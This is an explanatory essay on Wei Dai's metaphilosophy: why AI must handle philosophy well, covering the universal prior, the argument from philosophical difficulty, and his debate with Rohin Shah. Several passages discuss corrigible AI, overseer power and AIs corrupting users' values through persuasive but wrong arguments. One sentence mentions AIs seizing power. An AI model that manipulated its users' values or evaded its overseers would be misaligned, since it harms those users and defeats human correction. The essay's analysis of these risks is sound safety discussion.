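# Wei Dai on metaphilosophy and why AI must be good at philosophy

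## What is metaphilosophy, and why did Wei Dai connect it to AI?

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how people do it and what makes it correct. Its questions include why philosophers rarely settle their disputes, whether a philosophical claim can be true for every possible mind, and whether anyone could write down a method for philosophy the way logicians have written down what counts as a proof.

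Wei Dai, a computer engineer, brought these questions to artificial intelligence. According to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, the page for a 2026 podcast interview, he is known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency systems and for long-standing contributions to AI safety, decision theory (the study of how to choose well) and metaphilosophy. His concern is part of what researchers now call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good. Much of the difficulty lies in the last of these, because nobody can check that a system pursues what is good without some view of what is good, and philosophers have argued about that for over two thousand years.

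### The choice Dai posed in 2010

Dai made the connection in July 2010 in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, a short post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. Dai thought that the builders of a "Friendly AI", the term then used for a very powerful AI whose effects on the world would be good, had two options. They could solve most of the outstanding problems in philosophy themselves. Or they could solve metaphilosophy, which meant working out what philosophy is and how humans practise it, then program an AI to practise it the same way and leave the remaining problems to the AI. Dai expected them to have decades to do this but was not optimistic about either option.

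Dai thought metaphilosophy was "slightly easier" because less effort had gone into it and some easy discoveries might therefore remain. A commenter pointed out that academics had been publishing a journal called *Metaphilosophy* for forty years, so the neglect applied mainly to Dai's version of the question, how to mechanise philosophy.

In the discussion under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai said that solving metaphilosophy would mean understanding "doing philosophy" as well as we now understand doing mathematics or doing science. Mathematicians can state what a proof is and can use one to end an argument, but philosophers have no equivalent. Another commenter on the 2010 post doubted that more philosophy would supply one, and expected the answer to need a great deal of neuroscience, psychology and linguistics. Dai replied that people might have said the same of decision theory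 before John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern produced a mathematical theory of it without any of those sciences.

### Has philosophy made progress?

Dai's first mystery is that human philosophy works better than we should expect. As evidence that it works at all, he gave the history of probability and decision theory. People once had no concept of probability. Then they studied gambles and arrived at expected value, the average payoff with each outcome weighted by its probability. Later they developed subjective probability, which treats a probability as a degree of belief, and Bayesian updating, a rule for revising such beliefs on new evidence. They then arrived at the idea of an expected utility maximizer. This is an agent with a fixed utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and it picks the action with the highest expected value on that function.

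An agent of this kind needs beliefs to start from, and the universal prior supplies them by assigning a probability to every computable hypothesis. Hypotheses with shorter programs get more weight, and each extra bit of program length halves the weight. Dai's history ends with the discovery that Bayesian expected utility maximization and the universal prior are both probably wrong or incomplete, and he counted these doubts as progress too.

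Commenters objected that the examples no longer look like philosophy. One wrote that once a question gets a definite answer, it stops being philosophy and becomes mathematics or science, as natural philosophy became physics and moral philosophy gave rise to economics. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* also describes successful inquiries leaving philosophy to become new fields. Someone, apparently Dai, agreed in a reply and said this explains philosophy's poor reputation, because people look at the confusing questions that remain and forget the ones that have moved to other fields.

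That defence works, but it also makes success hard to establish. If answered questions leave philosophy by definition, the state of the subject today is not evidence of either failure or success, and a supporter can credit philosophy with any science that has a philosopher somewhere in its ancestry. One commenter therefore asked for recent examples. Another answered that no field had split off in the previous thirty years and perhaps none in the previous 150. Others suggested psychology, decision theory, and the logics that Saul Kripke gave a firm basis around 1960 and that computer scientists now use.

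Dai's best answer was that problems in the world do not come as equations, so somebody first has to find the concepts that let others write the equations down. On this reading, he is claiming that humans can sometimes find a method for a question when they don't have one, which is narrower than "philosophy is effective" and easier to defend. This is also the ability he wanted an AI to have. But the post never defined "philosophy". Several readers asked for a definition, and one complained that Dai counted mathematics as philosophy when he needed successes but contrasted the two elsewhere.

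### An intelligent agent that cannot question its prior

Some intelligent agents could never take the last step in Dai's history, which was to doubt the universal prior. His example is an expected utility maximizer that starts from the universal prior and updates by Bayes' rule. The details come from a thought experiment in *is induction unformalizable?* (Dai, 2005), which he had posted to a mailing list five years earlier.

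Aliens arrive and announce that some laws of physics are uncomputable, meaning that no computer program could reproduce them. As proof they offer a black box that solves the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this in every case. The box takes one query an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no fault. Many people are ready to buy one. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale, because it assigns zero probability to such boxes existing and attributes the correct answers to chance.

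Bayes' rule shows why no test can move it. Let H be the hypothesis that the box is genuine and E the evidence from the tests:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The universal prior covers only computable hypotheses, so P(H) = 0 and the right-hand side is zero whatever evidence the agent receives. A person who starts by giving the box one chance in a billion of being genuine, however, can be persuaded by its answers. If the only rival explanation is that the box guesses yes or no at random, each correct answer doubles the odds that it is genuine. The odds are about even after 30 correct answers and roughly a million to one in favour after 50, which take a little over two days.

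The limit is on what the agent can believe, and it may still predict very well. Dai's example of the fraud-prevention AI was too crude in this respect. A commenter on the 2010 post described a computable impostor, a box that recognises every program that can be proved to halt by a proof shorter than some astronomical length. The universal prior gives such impostors a positive probability, so the agent would come to expect right answers from the box without ever believing it was genuine.

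Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the founder of LessWrong, put the general point when Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, returned to the subject. The universal prior amounts to a weighted mixture of all computable ways of predicting. Call the mixture M, and let Q be any one computable predictor, with weight 2^−k in the mixture. For every sequence of observations x,

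M(x) ≥ 2^−k × Q(x), and so −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ Q(x) + k.

The left side of the second inequality is the agent's total penalty for giving low probability to what happened. This penalty can exceed Q's by at most k, however long the sequence runs and whether or not its source is computable. If human reasoning is computable, it is one of the Qs.

Dai granted that a computable human could not beat the universal prior at prediction scored this way, and looked for other ways to beat it. In one, an adversary that can compute things no computer program can simulates an agent using the universal prior, and always supplies the symbol the agent thinks less likely. The simple rule "always guess 0" then gets more guesses right than the agent does, by a margin that grows without limit. Yudkowsky answered that he expected the agent's probabilities to settle so close to 50 per cent that its total penalty would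 be only finitely larger than that of a predictor that treated the sequence as fair coin flips. He added that such an adversary could defeat any decision procedure it could simulate.

Another of Dai's cases, which is harder to dismiss, involves the Busy Beaver function, BB(n), which grows faster than any function a program can compute. A person can believe that an event has one chance in BB(100), see a payoff of BB(101), and take the bet without being able to calculate either number. An agent that must write its probabilities as computed numerals cannot reason this way. In the comments on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Yudkowsky allowed that reasoning in symbols might give better decisions in some such cases, though not better predictions of experience. It is unclear whether this limitation matters in practice. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai later listed as an open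 question whether an AI of this design would do as well as any other despite lacking what we would consider correct beliefs.

Richer priors have the same problem. Dai considered one for machines that can consult a halting oracle, and found that it gives zero probability to anything that solves the halting problem for those machines. He also considered weighting hypotheses by the length of their description in set theory. That prior gives zero probability to a device that can decide the truth of every set-theoretic statement, since set theory has no finite description of such a device. In 2009 he made a more general argument. Given any probability distribution P, one can describe an object as "the first object to which P assigns less than some extremely small probability". This description is short and nearly complete, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give the object far more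 probability than P does. P is therefore not the universal distribution it was meant to be.

A human reader can follow this argument for any P and conclude that P is inadequate, but the agent has no step at which to do so. One commenter asked what it could mean to "realize that a prior is wrong", given that the prior fixes how the agent's beliefs change. The commenter meant this as an objection, but it fairly describes Dai's point. The more serious objection is that the human may be wrong. We have only intuition to support giving uncomputable physics a probability above zero, and Dai's 2005 message left open whether induction cannot be formalised, the right formalism has yet to be found, or the intuition is flawed.

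Dai's other example concerns Bayesian updating itself. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor of behaviour tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that updates on seeing tails has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. Yet before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes why Dai's own proposal, updateless decision theory, recommends paying. The agent gives the heads and tails worlds equal weight even after learning which one it is in. Some commenters held that Bayesian updating is always right and that the only problem is how to approximate it.

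### Why can humans do philosophy at all?

If high intelligence does not guarantee philosophical ability, we need to explain why humans can do philosophy. Natural selection has no foresight, and a talent for finding faults in theories of probability would have been of little use to foragers or early farmers. Dai would have expected human progress in philosophy to be closer to zero.

Machine learning researchers use the term "distributional shift" for a change that puts a person or an AI in situations unlike those it learned from. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai wrote that trouble with such shifts seemed to be a root of many safety problems, including human ones. Yet people can do some abstract philosophy, even though it is very different from anything that shaped the human brain.

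The 2010 post offers three possible explanations for humans' philosophical ability, each with different implications for AI. The ability may be nearly universal among possible minds, with utility maximizers as unusual exceptions, so a capable AI of any design would probably have it. It may be a side effect of selection for something else, in which case an AI's chance of having it depends largely on what was selected for and whether making an AI involves anything similar. Or the ability may be rare, and humans were lucky to get it. Dai did not know how to tell which explanation was right.

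Most of the commenters who addressed the puzzle leaned towards the view that our ability to do philosophy is a side effect. One thought that selection for telling stories and winning political arguments would produce creatures able to do philosophy "albeit not terribly well", which is about what we observe. Another rewrote the post with astronomy in place of philosophy to suggest that there was no mystery, since eyes that evolved to spot predators can also see stars. A third defended something like luck, because only minds capable of abstract reflection could wonder about it.

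One commenter questioned how much humans have really achieved. If people had a blind spot like the Bayesian agent's, one that no search could reveal, they would never notice it, so we can learn little about the errors philosophers cannot catch from those they have caught. Dai accepted this but thought there was a reasonable chance that humans have no such blind spots, because a single general ability to philosophise might, with enough raw intelligence, overcome them all. Someone else suggested that humans instead use so many unrelated rules of thumb that these never all fail in the same place. Nobody in the exchange had evidence for either view. The difference matters for building the ability into a machine, since a single ability is presumably easier to copy than many rules of thumb.

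Sixteen years later, Dai still had not found the answer. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, posted in July 2026, he wrote that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress, and listed our failure to understand the nature of philosophy among humanity's flaws.

### Decision theory and ethics

Dai's second mystery is why some philosophical questions seem to have answers that hold for everybody, while others may have answers only for humans. If the universal prior is wrong, its wrongness does not seem to depend on any quirk of the human mind, and we are inclined to call a Bayesian agent defective if it cannot see the error. In ethics, however, Dai thought that objective truth either does not exist or is much harder to find, and he borrowed Yudkowsky's picture of morality as a huge computation particular to human minds. The difference is puzzling because questions about priors and ethics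 are both about what one ought to do, and a utility maximizer would be equally unresponsive to arguments about either.

Some readers denied the contrast between morality and rationality. One wrote that we can define moral agents as those that respond to moral arguments and rational agents as those that respond to arguments about rationality, which makes both subjects objective in the same limited sense. Another observed that when an agent with an odd prior keeps losing bets, we might conclude that making money was never its goal.

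Dai's comments under the post also make the distinction less clear. When asked, in effect, whether the right prior is more like the right decision theory or the right utility function, he leaned towards the utility function, though he was very uncertain. This is in tension with the post, whose main example of an objective truth is that a prior is wrong. On ethics, he added that he sometimes suspected there is an objective morality after all, and that people are still too philosophically incompetent to find it.

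The contrast has weakened further since. In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai was no longer sure that updateless decision theory was on the right track, and listed seven problems that it raises or leaves open. One is that the theory turns rival views about how to reason from one's own existence into differences of preference, so a question about rationality would become a question about values. Another arises in a population where most agents follow the theory or a close relative of it, and a few follow the older causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes. If the agents are paired at random for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can tell who is who, the few causal reasoners do better. Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of the seven problems. He had been working on them, or hoping others would solve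 them, when he mostly gave up decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy.

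## Why would a good future with AI depend on philosophy?

In 2010 Dai took it for granted that the builders of a powerful AI would have to do something about philosophy. He set out the reasons in a short post in February 2019, remarking that he had been pushing the argument since the early days without much success. As Dai put it in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), the problem remains even if everything else about the AI goes well. His reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

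1. A good long-term future requires us to get many philosophical questions right.
2. Those questions are hard for humans to answer.
3. Every known way of getting the answers in a world with advanced AI is easy to get wrong, because people have weaknesses, compete with one another and coordinate badly.
4. So something will probably go wrong, and safe AI is a smaller target than it looks.

### Which questions?

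Dai gave examples that August in a list for philosophers, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*. One is how two AIs that want to merge should combine their preferences. When a reader supposed that the AIs would do this however they liked, Dai replied that somebody has to program them to do it one way or another. Users would also need answers under some safety schemes, in which an AI asks its user when it is unsure about an important choice.

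Another question is how to share the benefits of AI. It might be fair to give everyone now alive an equal share, or a share that depends on how much AI they can afford, and people who lived in the past or will live in the future may also have claims. Dai also asked whether we should care much more about a universe that can carry out more computation, and what each alignment proposal assumes about the nature of morality. Under the heading "metaphilosophical paternalism", he asked whether people are likely to produce a good outcome if they each use their share of the benefits according to their own philosophical views. If not, someone would have to protect them from their own bad philosophy.

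The list doesn't show that wrong answers would be disastrous, since societies already distribute wealth without first agreeing on a theory of justice. A commenter called William_S raised this under the February post, suggesting that solving philosophy well enough for "a pretty good future" might be fairly easy even if the best possible future is out of reach. Dai referred him to an earlier argument that our choices may affect universes far larger than our own, in which case we could lose most of the value at stake through a philosophical mistake. He granted a significant chance that we "could just get lucky", for instance if such influence turns out to be impossible, but did not want to rely on luck.

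William_S had in mind a pretty good future in which humanity's descendants live happy lives. He accepted that we risk losing a great deal by neglecting philosophy, and so should put more effort into it, but he did not accept that such a future is doomed without much more progress. Dai answered that AI might corrupt people's values, which would threaten even this more modest future. For anyone who isn't moved by the prospect of influencing other universes, most of the first premise therefore depends on that danger.

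### Five routes to the answers

At first, Dai saw three ways to get the answers, including the two he had posed in 2010. He later added two more that others had proposed.

The most direct approach is to solve all the important philosophical problems in advance, but the programmers would then have to know whose answers were right. In population ethics, which compares futures with different people or different numbers of people, proofs show that every possible theory has some unattractive implication.

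If we solved metaphilosophy instead, we could apply that one solution to every philosophical question. But metaphilosophy is itself a branch of philosophy, and it may be just as hard as the problems we would otherwise have to solve.

An AI could also learn philosophical reasoning from people, or simulate people working on the problems. Neither approach would require a theory of philosophy, but the AI might copy human errors along with human insight, or learn what persuades people instead of what is true.

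Dai also discussed the "long reflection", an idea he thought he had taken from an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill. Humanity would stop technological progress after inventing AI but before colonising space, and spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with help from AIs. Dai thought it fairly likely that we would need at least a hundred years. Even that would require every government and company to hold back for generations, though each could gain by breaking the agreement.

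Finally, developers could make AI corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and helps its overseers keep control of it. Some users would care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs would keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe while they worked out the answers. The future would be mostly good if enough users cared and nobody's philosophical ignorance caused a disaster in the meantime. One commenter warned that people might be horrified by what others did with their shares.

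Another commenter dismissed the list as an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had only claimed to list the ways he and others had thought of, and that failing to find an easy one over several years is evidence that the problem is hard. The commenter agreed that this is some evidence, but countered that quantum electrodynamics became physicists' most precise theory even though its mathematics is still inconsistent. Work on AI alignment, the commenter argued, might likewise succeed with its philosophical foundations unfinished. Physicists, however, could check their calculations against experiments.

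### Value corruption

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a newsletter on alignment, was most hopeful about corrigible AI. In a comment he planned to publish in the newsletter, he wrote that this approach would "just work", because enough overseers would care about the philosophical questions to get them solved. He added that he was very uncertain and that almost nobody was working on the problem.

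Dai's main objection was value corruption, a change in people's values that they would reject if they reasoned well. Someone can cause it deliberately by using a persuasive AI to win people over to a cause. A helpful AI might also cause it by accident, by giving its user convincing but wrong arguments, or so much power, over a space colony for example, that he no longer cares about what he used to value. An AI that obeys such a user will then act on his corrupted values.

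Shah was "super unsure" about deliberate corruption. He thought policy work on incentives might help, and he agreed that corrigible AI with good overseers does not clearly solve the problem. He was less worried about accidental corruption, because overseers who care about philosophy would already be alert to changes in their values and could make this concern clear to an AI, which would then be careful.

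Dai saw several difficulties with this. Companies compete for customers, so their AIs would probably obey end users, who may be neither careful nor interested in philosophy. If the AIs instead obeyed the companies or their overseers, those people would hold tremendous power, which is itself corrupting. In a fast-moving world, a careful AI would also have to consult its overseer often, and its questions might change the overseer's values. Even people who want to avoid these risks may not know how.

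In reply, Shah hoped that overseers would hold most of the power and that wider governance would stop end users from doing much harm to others, though he agreed that the overseers' power was a problem. The AI could help develop a theory of value corruption and wait until it was ready before asking dangerous questions. That would work if the overseers were able to wait. They would also have to judge whether the theory was right, and what counts as corrupting a person's values is a philosophical question.

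Dai thought the two most promising technical approaches were to solve metaphilosophy well enough for an AI to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, and to build a hybrid design that would consult idealised humans. Shah asked whether value corruption was an equally powerful objection to these approaches. Dai thought it was not, because an AI with a standard of good reasoning independent of its user could undo the damage later, whereas a purely corrigible AI could rely only on the user's altered judgment.

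By then Shah had accepted that the objections counted against "just work", and he later removed his optimism from the newsletter entry. Dai conceded that his arguments were not conclusive. He mainly wanted people not to neglect the other approaches, and did not want to stop them from working on corrigibility.

### Would philosophy fall further behind technology?

Shah then asked why an overseer and a corrigible AI could not solve metaphilosophy together, since the AI should make the work easier. Dai doubted that an AI would help much if people had made little progress on metaphilosophy by the time AI reached human level, especially compared with how much it would speed up technology.

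Shah saw two ways to read this. Perhaps metaphilosophy is so hard that AI won't be able to help, but that would be true or false whatever we do now, so it gives us no reason to start now. Or perhaps AI won't be able to help unless we start now, but he saw no argument for this. He also pointed out that technology already advances faster than philosophy, so this would count against AI only if the gap grew faster with AI than without it. Shah thought the gap might even shrink, because humans are "just barely" capable of philosophy and so there might be more room for improvement in philosophy.

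Whether AI widens the gap between technological and philosophical progress depends on how one measures it. If AI makes both ten times as fast, their ratio stays the same, but technology pulls ahead ten times as quickly in calendar time. This is a problem if people still need years to absorb a new philosophical idea, but harmless if AI speeds that up too.

Dai gave two reasons to expect AI to speed up philosophy less than technology. The obvious way to speed up philosophy with machine learning looked risky to him, and nobody had proposed a better one. He also expected AI companies to spend more on technical ability than on philosophical ability, because there is more market demand for it.

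In the discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Shah replied that most new technology needs real-world experiments, which yield little data, while plenty of philosophical writing is freely available online. He expected AIs to have roughly the human mix of abilities, because developers would produce them in much the way that humans were "developed". Shah admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism. The one he offered was that philosophical progress in recent centuries seemed to have improved the world faster than technology had caused harmful distributional shifts. He immediately acknowledged the flaw that if our ancestors' values had been corrupted, we would not see it that way, because we would have inherited the corrupted values.

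Dai also could find no ground truth in philosophy, meaning an independent check, such as an experiment or a formal proof, that shows whether an answer is right. Technology has such checks, and perhaps ten times as much written material to learn from as philosophy does. Developers can therefore apply machine learning aggressively to technology, and many of the mistakes will show up in practice. Dai conceded that AIs might develop philosophical ability for the same unknown reason that humans did, but asked how we would know whether an AI was helping us with philosophy or leading us "off the rails".

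Shah called this last point "a strong argument for your position". He also agreed that the lack of ground truth matters if AIs work on philosophical problems directly. If they work indirectly, through human reasoning, he thought the lack was a reason to be pessimistic about metaphilosophy, but not to expect technology to gain an advantage. He replied that the greater effort going into technology only continues the status quo.

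Dai's question also supplies the argument Shah had found missing. Unless people already understand what makes philosophical reasoning good, they will have to trust an AI's philosophical work because they can't check it, so there is reason to study the question before the AI arrives. People still disagree about how much ordinary training might do without such preparation, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks no advance solution is needed. Forethought interviewed Dai in 2026 on topics including whether the "wisdom" of leading AIs must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

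### A pause in AI development

Shah said the root of the problem is that people have poor moral judgment in unfamiliar situations and progress keeps creating such situations. Dai said this made sense. He doesn't see AI as the root and would still be quite concerned without it, but he thought moral and philosophical progress would then have a better chance of keeping up.

Dai therefore wants a pause in AI development as well as more research. In later comments, he wrote that without a long pause, perhaps of several decades, we would probably fail to deal with at least one of the risks that remain even if AIs never seize power. He would combine the pause with efforts to raise human intelligence, so that each generation of researchers could work faster than the last.

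MacAskill also favours slowing down, but mainly once AI reaches human level, and he doubts the value of a very long pause. On his estimate, extending the period of fastest AI progress from six months to a year does at least as much good as extending it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. Dai disagrees because a near-best future may require solutions to several problems at once. To illustrate this he used a formula for the chance of success, which we can read as the chance of solving a single problem after a pause of x years:

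f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

The chance is 50 per cent with no pause, 75 per cent after ten years and 87.5 per cent after twenty, so the first decade adds twice as much as the second. If we must solve four such problems, the chance of solving them all is f(x)⁴, or about 6 per cent with no pause, 32 per cent after ten years and 59 per cent after twenty, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. Dai included this point in his November 2025 list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, where he suggested that short pauses may be worth surprisingly little. The calculation treats the problems as independent and essential. Short pauses look better if solving one problem makes the others easier, or if solving three of the four would still give us most of the value.

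Dai is "very worried" about humans doing philosophy too, but he still thinks a pause would help. Humans seem to have made progress over the long run, and he thinks they are better at philosophy, relative to their technical ability, than current AIs are. Researchers could also use the pause to study metaphilosophy, and an early pause would make later ones easier to arrange.

### Few philosophers, and "illegible" problems

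Six years after the 2019 list, Dai reported that a few philosophers had called it useful or said they might work on some of the problems, but he knew of no concrete results. Amanda Askell of Anthropic was the only philosopher he could name who worked in alignment or closely with alignment researchers. One philosopher replied that 99 per cent of academic philosophers had never heard of these questions, and that perhaps fifty philosophers engaged with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The term "metaphilosophy" may also have discouraged discussion. A reader who cared about the subject commented on the 2023 post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that he seldom discussed it because the concept was "hopelessly broad".

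A philosopher who had moved to AI safety full-time gave Dai the fullest answer. He agreed that the problems were important and had seriously considered working on them, but found them nearly intractable. Academic philosophers already debated many of them. To say anything new about one, he would have to study at least ten papers and probably write a book that few people would read. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle the main questions of ethics, and convinced very few of his colleagues.

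This philosopher preferred to wait for corrigible AI assistants, which could map each debate by listing every view, the objections to it, and the replies. Dai answered that such a map grows exponentially, and that nobody knows how much of it we need to settle a question. Philosophers who have read the same literature already disagree about what follows from it. If an AI added more than anyone could read, people would be tempted to let it draw the conclusions too.

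The exchange partly inspired *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, which Dai posted in November 2025. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow an AI's release until it is solved. If they overlook a problem or don't understand it, it is illegible, and they may release the AI anyway. Dai concluded that solving a legible problem can do harm, because it brings the release date forward and leaves less time for the remaining problems. He argued that making an illegible problem legible is "almost as good as solving it", since leaders will then wait for a solution. The idea came to him as he wondered why he felt bad that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had long wanted more philosophers in the field.

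Several readers doubted that leaders would wait. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai's reasoning depends on leaders responding to at least some of the problems they understand. If they ignore even obvious problems, making more problems obvious will not delay a release. The same reader wondered whether legible problems tend to be the important ones, in which case Dai's advice would draw scarce talent away from urgent work.

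He now hoped philosophers would begin by explaining the problems to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public, and no longer necessarily wanted them to work on the problems directly. The philosopher who preferred to wait for AI assistants agreed that explaining the problems would be valuable, mainly because people would then be more likely to have future AIs work on them.

After listing the problems he had tried to explain over the years, from probability theory to the corrupting effects of power, Dai felt "some hopelessness" about getting people to understand them all. He thought it might do more good to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see. He also hoped that future AI advisers might understand the problems where people had not, but the AIs would have to be good at philosophy to do so.

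## What does Dai think philosophy is, and could an AI copy it?

Dai's 2010 post never defined philosophy, and readers complained. He gave his fullest answer nine years later in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, which describes the subject in several ways, each leading to the next. Together, these descriptions explain why he expects a machine to have trouble copying philosophy.

### A slow method for unfamiliar questions

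Dai begins with the idea that philosophy is what people do with confusing questions, meaning those they have no established method for answering. He thinks we lack a method for a question when it is unlike the questions we learned from, so philosophy is a way of handling distributional shift. People sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar and feel confused, whereas a machine learning system would confidently give a nearly random answer. His examples include whether it is worse to torture one person or to put a speck of dust in the eyes of an enormous number of people, and whether insects or some learning algorithms deserve moral concern. Carlsmith makes a similar connection in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, where he treats philosophy as central to how we extend our concepts to new situations.

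One commenter thought a Bayesian agent could have a similar feeling. An agent that has seen a coin land heads 1,000 times will be nearly certain that it always does. A single tail makes it less certain, so it should bet less and explore more. But such an agent can only be unsure which of its existing hypotheses is true, which is why the aliens' black box never confused Dai's fraud-prevention AI.

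Dai suspects that philosophy can solve problems of every kind, though his only support is that we seem to have no reason to think otherwise. It is also very slow. Someone can work on a philosophical problem for a lifetime without gaining much confidence in an answer, which is why unfamiliar situations are still dangerous for people. He thinks philosophy is therefore best used to find faster methods for particular kinds of problems. Philosophers have already developed logic for mathematics, the scientific method for questions about nature, and decision theory for choices. Dai would now use philosophy to find a faster method for philosophical problems themselves.

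Two commenters doubted that this last step would be easier than ordinary philosophy. One said we would be sceptical of someone who could not understand mathematics and proposed to work on meta-mathematics instead. The other said that walking is much easier than programming a robot to walk. This commenter expected philosophers to solve many particular problems first, then notice that a few techniques had produced most of the solutions, and then find reasons to trust those techniques on new problems.

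Dai answered that people can already do philosophy, though very slowly, just as they can already walk. He also thought a general class of problems might be easier to understand than a hard case within it. For example, the designers of an AI with a good decision theory don't need to understand every decision it will face. The history of logic supports the commenter, since mathematicians had been writing accepted proofs for two thousand years before anyone wrote down a full set of rules for them. Philosophers have worked for as long but have far fewer accepted solutions to generalise from.

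### Proofs and debates

A mathematician can end a dispute by producing a proof, give or take a few rounds in which others find gaps and someone repairs them. Dai compares this to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Philosophy looks to him more like a debate with no fixed number of rounds. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", we can write the difference like this:

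- A theorem: ∃ a proof that passes the check.
- A philosophical claim: ∃ an argument, ∀ objections to it, ∃ a reply, ∀ objections to the reply, and so on.

The polynomial hierarchy ranks some computational problems by how many times their definitions must switch between ∃ ("there exists") and ∀ ("for all"), with NP on the first level. Dai expects philosophy to rank high on this or any other measure of difficulty, including how long a person or a civilisation would take.

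One commenter traced the difference to how people check arguments. A mathematician can break any proof into steps that follow from agreed axioms, and each step takes only a moment to check. Philosophers have no agreed list of permitted steps. Someone may later find an argument against a step that everybody accepted, and someone else may then find an argument against that objection.

Another commenter thought Dai had overestimated the difficulty, because if the job of philosophy is to find methods, philosophers don't have to solve the hardest problems those methods apply to. This seems right on Dai's own account, since the people who developed logic did not have to prove every theorem. But the argument doesn't show how hard it is to find a method for philosophy itself.

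### A machine that may always change its answer

Dai last compares philosophy to a General Turing Machine, an idea from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, gives its answer when it stops. A General Turing Machine may run forever and revise what it has written. It solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its final answer is correct.

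Such a machine can solve the halting problem, which no ordinary program can. Given any program, it does the following:

1. Write "does not halt".
2. Simulate the program one step at a time.
3. If the program stops, replace the answer with "halts".

If the program runs forever, the machine's first answer is right and never changes. If the program stops after a trillion steps, the machine corrects its answer then. Either way, it changes its answer at most once, and the answer is right from some point on.

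This doesn't contradict Turing's proof, because an observer who sees "does not halt" can't tell whether a correction is still to come. If we could compute a long enough waiting time for every program, we could run each program for that long on an ordinary computer and trust the result, which Turing proved impossible. For programs of a given length, the necessary wait is a version of the Busy Beaver function.

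The other answer, "halts", is certain as soon as it appears. Philosophical answers are rarely even this certain, so a machine that counts halting programs may be a closer match. It simulates all programs up to some length at once, starting its count at zero and adding one whenever a program stops. It will reach the correct total after finitely many revisions. But some of the programs never stop, so the machine keeps running and never indicates that its latest total is final.

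Philosophers have made late corrections of this kind. One commenter recalled that for about 2,300 years the accepted view was that knowledge is justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier found counterexamples. If someone glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, their belief about the time is justified and true, but most of us would not call it knowledge.

The comparison explains how a method could be reliable in the long run and still give us little reason to trust its current answers, but it does not show that philosophy is such a method. We can prove that the halting machine settles on the right answer, but nobody has proved that philosophers would ever stop changing their minds, or that they would be right if they did. Two civilisations might settle on different answers. A General Turing Machine also works on a fixed input, while philosophers keep receiving new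 evidence and their cultures influence what they find convincing.

### Protecting human thought or imitating it

Dai reasons that if a General Turing Machine were our only way to solve some important problems, we would want to find out how it works and build copies. Until we could, we would put "layers and layers of protection" around it. For philosophy, such protection might mean halting technological progress, either by global agreement or because one group had gained enough power to impose it. Or it might mean having AIs take their goals from simulated humans in a safe virtual environment. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai described a colleague who was fairly confident of a similar outcome, in which the first human-level AI gains a big lead and, if aligned, works out how to turn people into software and then leaves the philosophical questions to them.

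A commenter on the 2019 post doubted that anyone could specify a process of human reasoning that was certain to reach the right result. Dai imagined a group of the best philosophers and AI researchers working without time pressure, under well-chosen rules for how they treat one another, and free to hand work to other reasoning processes. He did not think the details would be hugely difficult to work out. But choosing the members and the rules already requires some view of what good philosophy is, and protecting the group from time pressure does not correct a mistake it would never find by itself.

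The alternative is to train a machine learning system on the record of human philosophy until it approximates human philosophy well enough. Dai saw two problems with this. The record leaves out what happens inside people's heads, which may make the task very hard or impossible. And without knowing how human philosophy works, we could not tell whether the system would eventually settle on the same answers as people.

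Even an AI that copied human philosophy perfectly would fall short of what Dai wants. When a reader proposed studying philosophy as a social process, Dai replied that he was mainly interested in how philosophical reasoning "ideally ought to work", because people do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise the good kind. His example was Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and you may take both or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box. Many professional philosophers would take both, and Dai thinks they are wrong. He wants a theory that would let an AI improve on human philosophy and persuade people to trust the result.

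### Proposing, evaluating and changing one's mind

To show more exactly what a copy might miss, Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- **A.** Propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- **B.** Evaluate the ones that already exist.
- **C.** Update a hidden state, in light of past arguments, that changes how one does A and B.

For instance, because of Part C, a philosopher who has spent years on Gettier's counterexamples will propose different definitions of knowledge than a beginner would, and will notice faults that a beginner would miss.

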